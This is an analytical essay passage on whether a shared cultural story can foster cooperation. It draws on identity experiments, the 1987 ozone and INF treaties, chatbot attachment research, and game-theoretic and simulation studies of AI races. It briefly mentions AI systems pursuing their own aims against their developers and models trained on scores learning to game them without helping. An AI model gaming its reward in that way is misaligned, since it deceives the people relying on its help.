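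Strengthening people's bond with humanity may not change how they act. Sparkman, Kleive and Ngu (2022), in *Does Activating the Human Identity Improve Health-Related Behaviors During COVID-19?*, ran two experiments with 675 people in total. In the first, some participants looked at a picture of the Earth and wrote for three minutes about what they had in common with people everywhere, while others wrote about triangles. Across both experiments, thinking about humanity strengthened the bond by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. It did not increase people's concern for humanity, their intentions to protect others from infection or their willingness to help.

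The closest test of a shared story is Reinhardt and Whitehouse's *What kinds of speeches motivate climate action?* (2025). They showed participants in the United States, Britain and South Africa videos of Ralph Regenvanu, then Vanuatu's climate minister, and analyzed 2,705 responses. His four speeches appealed respectively to scientific evidence, the injustice of climate change, experiences people share everywhere, and humanity's common ancestry. The ancestry speech made people feel most at one with humanity. All four increased donations to a climate charity, but the ancestry speech increased them no more than the others.

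The speaker may also matter. In an earlier British version, Whitehouse, a Western academic, gave the speeches himself, and the ancestry speech did not significantly increase the sense of oneness or donations. A universal story may work only if listeners believe the people telling it speak for more than one part of the world.

In an American experiment in *Why care for humanity?* (2024), the same two researchers found that a talk on common ancestry strengthened people's bonds with humanity, other Americans and their extended families. The talk did not significantly change how people split hypothetical money between an American and a person from anywhere in the world, but they were already dividing it fairly evenly, so there was little bias to correct. It did lead Democrats and Republicans to divide money more equally between the two parties, which gives some support to Gafni's hope that a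 common story can soften rivalry.

All these interventions lasted minutes, while Gafni wants to change the culture people grow up with, so the results don't rule out a larger effect from years of education. But Temple needs evidence that such an effect exists, and the findings on small groups are only a partial substitute. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, a 2025 review, reports a strong positive effect of group identification on cooperation, but in groups whose members deal with one another, unlike humanity as a whole.

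In *Institutions and Cooperation*, Jin, Spadaro and Balliet combined the results of many experiments on conflicts between individual and collective interests. Of the features they compared, sanctions and communication raised cooperation most. Sanctions correspond to the penalty in the game above. Communication is closer to Gafni's resonance, although people can also use it just to make promises and agree on a plan.

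### Two treaties from 1987

Two agreements from the end of the Cold War offer a larger test. The first is the Montreal Protocol, which governments adopted in September 1987 to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, including communist states, monarchies and theocracies.

The treaty gave them material reasons to do so. Members had to restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, so staying out risked losing suppliers and customers. From 1990, richer members paid into a fund that covered poorer members' costs of switching to substitutes, and China and India joined soon afterward. Members could also suspend the treaty privileges of a country that broke the rules. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions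 fell after the authorities there acted. Countries have phased out about 99 percent of the controlled ozone-depleting substances, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by around 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

Ozone depletion was an easier problem than climate change because relatively few companies made the chemicals responsible and substitutes were affordable. Gafni could also describe the wish to avoid skin cancer as a shared value, but governments already had that wish and acted on it without agreeing about the nature of the universe.

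The second agreement is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Each side could inspect the other's sites at short notice, and inspectors kept a permanent watch outside one plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.

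The treaty's eventual collapse gives Gafni a better argument. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. An agreement between states that distrust each other may last only as long as it suits both. But the end of inspections is an equally plausible explanation for the collapse, which also did not undo the destruction of the original missiles.

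Personal relations probably helped to produce the treaty. Reagan and Gorbachev had met several times, and in 1985 they had jointly declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. That declaration stated a shared purpose, and their meetings may have produced some of the mutual recognition that Temple asks for. But the two leaders were still far from sharing a story, and Reagan still insisted on verification.

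### Similar values on both sides of a war

Segall's question about Israel and Iran raises the opposite difficulty, that of two peoples with similar values whose countries were at war. Gafni first spoke of the study hall of the Talmud, where people can be "fierce combatants and filled with love," and then turned to the Iranian regime. Segall explained that he had been comparing the peoples, not their governments, and added that both peoples deserved better governments.

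If Segall is right about the peoples, similar values are not enough for peace. Gafni's argument can still hold, since he claims only that a shared story is necessary, and two peoples may hold similar values without recognizing them in each other. But his answer moved the obstacle from the peoples to a government. A story that brought ordinary Iranians and Israelis closer would not stop a war unless it also changed the people who command the armies or led to their replacement.

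Stein's remarks in the conversation suggest a smaller foundation for agreement. He said that deep disagreements about value help drive wars, but that nobody would survive a war fought with today's most advanced weapons and most of humanity would prefer that everything not die. He then asked how anyone could enforce moral standards under those conditions. People can share an interest in survival without sharing a religion, and Iran had already made one enforceable bargain on a narrower basis. In 2015 it agreed with six powers, including the United States, to limit its nuclear program under international inspection in return for sanctions relief. Inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the main limits when the United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to exceed them the following year.

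## What the diagnosis says about AI and technology races

Gafni and Stein have said much more about what AI could do to people than about why companies and countries race to build it. They warn of both the death of humanity and the death of our humanity, but mostly the second.

When writing about extinction, Temple treats AI as a weapon that people use, like drones and psychological warfare, and says the danger grows as resources run short and non-state groups arm themselves. Many AI safety researchers worry more that an AI system will pursue its own aims against its developers' wishes.

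Temple's other warning is that "a small number of humans" have begun to perfect methods of large-scale social control, and that digital technology has sped up a long effort to replace politics with the prediction and manipulation of behavior. This leads to the TechnoFeudalism of Proposition 41. The 2025 edition has ten pages on TechnoFeudalism and four on the intimacy disorder as root cause. Stein told Segall that he fears people being "made to have no face," like the scripted background characters in a video game.

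### An unacknowledged religion

Stein came closest to explaining the race itself in the same conversation. He told Segall, "We're in a religious war," and identified the dominant side as a transhumanism that doesn't call itself a religion. Transhumanists think people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. Stein said they want AI to build Dyson spheres, vast structures that would capture the sun's energy, and data centers into which people could upload their minds. He called this their near-term geopolitical strategy and argued that no secular ideology could defeat it and that "the only answer is religion."

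Some prominent technologists do have hopes like these, but a government can want to develop AI first for military or commercial reasons without sharing them. Stein's own example of China also counts against him. He said China had already found a post-secular answer by returning to Confucianism and Taoism, yet it is one of the two main competitors in AI. Stein could reply that China races only because the United States does, but then pressure from a rival would explain China's behavior better than religion does.

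### Attachment to chatbots

Stein's recent work is on chatbots. In *Attachment Hacking and the Rise of AI Psychosis*, a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode released on 21 January 2026, he discussed people who lose touch with reality after long conversations with AI. He had analyzed dozens of cases by reading transcripts and interviewing people, and was collecting more with researchers at the University of North Carolina.

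Stein is more concerned about milder damage that no doctor would diagnose, according to *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We're Not Ready*, a companion article from the Center for Humane Technology. Attachment is the system by which infants bond with their caregivers, and Stein holds that it shapes every later relationship. A teddy bear comforts a child without any pretense that it is real, but he thinks chatbots exploit attachment, so that users come to prefer machines to friends, partners and parents.

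Stein argues that people constantly check their guesses about what others think and feel. In his view, a chatbot has no inner life to guess at, so hours of talking to one wear down the ability to tell a right guess from a wrong one. He attributes this ability to mirror neurons, cells that fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same. Neuroscientists disagree about how much these cells contribute to understanding other minds.

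The mechanism is still a hypothesis. Stein studied people who had already come to harm, so his cases cannot show how common the harm is and are weak evidence that chatbots caused it. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the researcher Stevie Chancellor said AI can start a downward spiral but does not create the biological conditions for delusions. The magazine reported that there was not yet enough research to tell whether the phenomenon is new.

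Temple's definition of intimacy applies better to a chatbot companion than to a war. The user may have feelings for the chatbot, but if Stein is right, the chatbot feels nothing in return, so there is no mutuality. But Stein's confidence that chatbots feel nothing is hard to reconcile with Temple's "proto-desire" in subatomic particles. Temple could say that a chatbot is a collection of parts, like a pile of sand, and not a true whole. That answer requires a test for which wholes can feel, which the intimacy equation does not provide.

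Stein suggests that AI tutors stick to their subject, that designers make machines more boring than people, and that praise come from people. He doesn't want to ban the technology. He also discussed "cognitive security" tools to keep AI from undermining people's agency in another podcast episode, the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Hacks Your Brain's Attachment System*. The Center for Humane Technology concedes that companions designed on his principles would be less addictive and less profitable. A company that adopted the principles alone would risk losing users to a competitor that didn't. A law covering every company would reduce that risk, regardless of what their executives believed about intimacy.

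In the Center for Humane Technology's *Welcome to the Attachment Economy* (2026), content director Sasha Fegan connects this business to races in general. Drawing on the scholar Sonja Amadae, she argues that game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, is a framework people chose and can give up. Amadae's test is whether someone would cooperate if the other person had cooperated first. Their argument, which is not Stein's, resembles Temple's criticism of win/lose metrics. AI developers seldom face that choice, however, because they cannot easily see whether their rivals have slowed down.

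### Why developers race

Applied to AI, Proposition 8 would roughly mean that developers measure success by being ahead of one another and share no larger identity, and that when one speeds up, the others see a threat and speed up too. This extension to AI developers is an inference, since Temple's own example was rival divisions within a company.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American think tank RAND, explain the race without referring to identity. They model two countries seeking artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for human thought on most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first gains *A*, and the other gains *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower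 country has a chance *x*, less than one half, of finishing first. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added risk of catastrophe.

Suppose the other country keeps to the baseline. Doing the same gives an even chance of winning. Accelerating raises that chance from one half to 1 − *x* but costs *c*, so it pays when:

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, the left side is 2. If *c* is 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, and both end up with an expected 5 instead of the 6 they would get if both held back. If *c* is 3, each country does better by holding back as long as the other does, so mutual restraint can last. But in both cases, if one country accelerates, the other does better by accelerating too, because a country that holds back alone faces the same danger and is more likely to lose.

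Abraham and colleagues trace racing to incentives and say distrust makes it harder to stop. Even if the danger outweighs the prize, each country needs to know that the other agrees and needs a way to verify the other's pace. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent for restraint between adversaries. The treaty also shows why verification matters, since it has no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons program after joining.

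Gafni's remedy can be modeled as a weight *w* that each country gives to the other's payoff. With *c* at 1, a country that accelerates alone gains 1 and lowers the other's payoff by 3, so restraint is the best response to restraint if *w* is above one third. But if the other country is already accelerating, joining in gains 2 and lowers the other's payoff by 2, so accelerating is still the better choice unless a country cares about its rival as much as itself. Concern can therefore make a truce possible, but each side still needs to know what the other is doing.

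Abraham and colleagues take the payoffs as given, so their model cannot show that values are unimportant. A country's payoff from coming second depends partly on how it expects the winner to use its power. Abraham and colleagues also assume that the two countries are alike, have the same information and beliefs, and direct their own companies.

Human players bring in some of the fears and loyalties that the equations omit. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 sessions of the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. On each turn, a team chooses up to two policies and divides its research effort, in secret if it likes, and a facilitator decides the outcome. The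 most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They urged governments to take safety seriously but often neglected it themselves. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost all games. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, defections were common. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader.

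Shared identity helped some teams cooperate. Players representing the Chinese government and a Chinese company often sat and planned together, though nobody had told them to. This supports Temple's view of what a common identity can do. But loyalty to a country also divided the players into rival blocs.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that values mattered near the end of the game, when the losing side feared that the winner's values would become permanent. The facilitators came to think that the best outcomes often required states with opposed ideologies to guarantee each other's autonomy. Such a guarantee is a promise to live with different stories, although Gafni could call autonomy a shared value, and the guarantee would suit Temple's federations of distinct nations. It could work by making defeat less frightening, which would be a smaller gap between *A* and *B* in RAND's model.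 The facilitators saw no easy way to stop a winner from breaking the promise.

These are the impressions of three facilitators who also helped design the game, ruled on players' moves and co-wrote the paper. They completed their standard report form for only 17 of the 43 games. They designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted. Most groups included people who worked on AI or were training to, so the sessions are better evidence of how informed people expect a race to go than of how a real one would go.

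### What blocks an agreement

In Intelligence Rising, governments that negotiated only near the end of the game, under time pressure, usually failed to find terms that suited both sides, and hastily drafted deals often broke down into cyberattacks or military conflict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of a team playing Microsoft that signs a treaty against advancing AI before the safety research is complete, then carries on in secret. The obstacle in that case is verification, because the other teams cannot see the cheating.

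A promise about what happens after the race is even harder to secure. Suppose China agreed that, if it developed the most advanced AI first, Western states could still build their own. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that to secure that promise, the two sides would have to build safeguards into the AI systems themselves and let someone check that they had done so. That would take unprecedented cooperation on the most sensitive national security technology. A shared story about the universe might make governments more willing to allow such checks, but inspectors would still need a way to find out what a rival's system could do.

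The games also give Gafni some support. Players had the best chance of a good outcome when they recognized the problem early, built trust over years of game time and then signed treaties with strict verification. Trust of that kind is close to what he asks for, although in the games it worked together with inspections. It was also fragile. A change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted agreements that other states had relied on.

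### Alignment and the time available

A binding agreement would not by itself make AI safe. AI alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend, and a developer with no rivals could still fail at it. In Intelligence Rising, Gruetzemacher and colleagues typically rolled dice to settle the outcome even when every team had kept an agreement to wait for safe AI. RAND's model omits this problem because it applies the cost *c* only to acceleration.

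AI training can go wrong for reasons unrelated to rivalry. If it rewards a model for high scores rather than for helping people, the model may learn to get high scores without helping. Temple might see this as another win/lose metric, but an engineer who accepted Temple's whole theory of value would still have to work out how to reward real help without also rewarding the appearance of it.

Gafni can answer that racing takes away the time this work needs. That is a good reason to want coordination, even for someone who thinks alignment is purely technical. He can also ask whose aims the AI should pursue, a question that better engineering cannot answer. A system that faithfully obeyed a few owners would be aligned in the technical sense and could still bring about TechnoFeudalism.

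Time is a harder problem for him. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that all three facilitators expected the world to be dramatically different in 10 or 20 years. Temple hopes to inspire a cultural movement on the scale of Romanticism, which could take longer than that.

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, have debated online whether "root cause" approaches to AI risk deserve support. Supporters point out that aligning the first few powerful systems would not stop a later developer from building a dangerous one. They add that other technologies will bring new risks, and that a society that deals with risks one at a time may eventually miss one. Critics reply that culture changes too slowly if advanced AI is only a few years away. They also doubt that one remedy could solve so many problems, and some cite controls on nuclear and chemical weapons as evidence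 that existing methods can work. Supporters answer that advanced AI may take longer than expected and that the internet has sped up cultural change. Their arguments make a reasonable case for having some people work on culture, but not for relying on cultural change to stop the present race.

Short timelines are also bad for treaties. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let the two countries choose whether to accelerate in each round until AGI arrives. If one accelerates, the other can punish it by accelerating too. This threat is weaker when AGI is likely to arrive soon, because a country that cheats may win before its rival can respond.

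Gafni could shorten his task by starting with the people who make the decisions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that a very small number of companies, and the states that govern them, hold most of the power to steer AI, partly because the newest models need so much computing power. A few hundred executives and officials might come to trust one another much sooner than eight billion people could adopt a new story. But that would be a far smaller remedy than a global Story of Value, and by Temple's standards it would also be dangerous, because a small group whose members trusted one another and controlled the most powerful AI could end the race and then rule everyone else.
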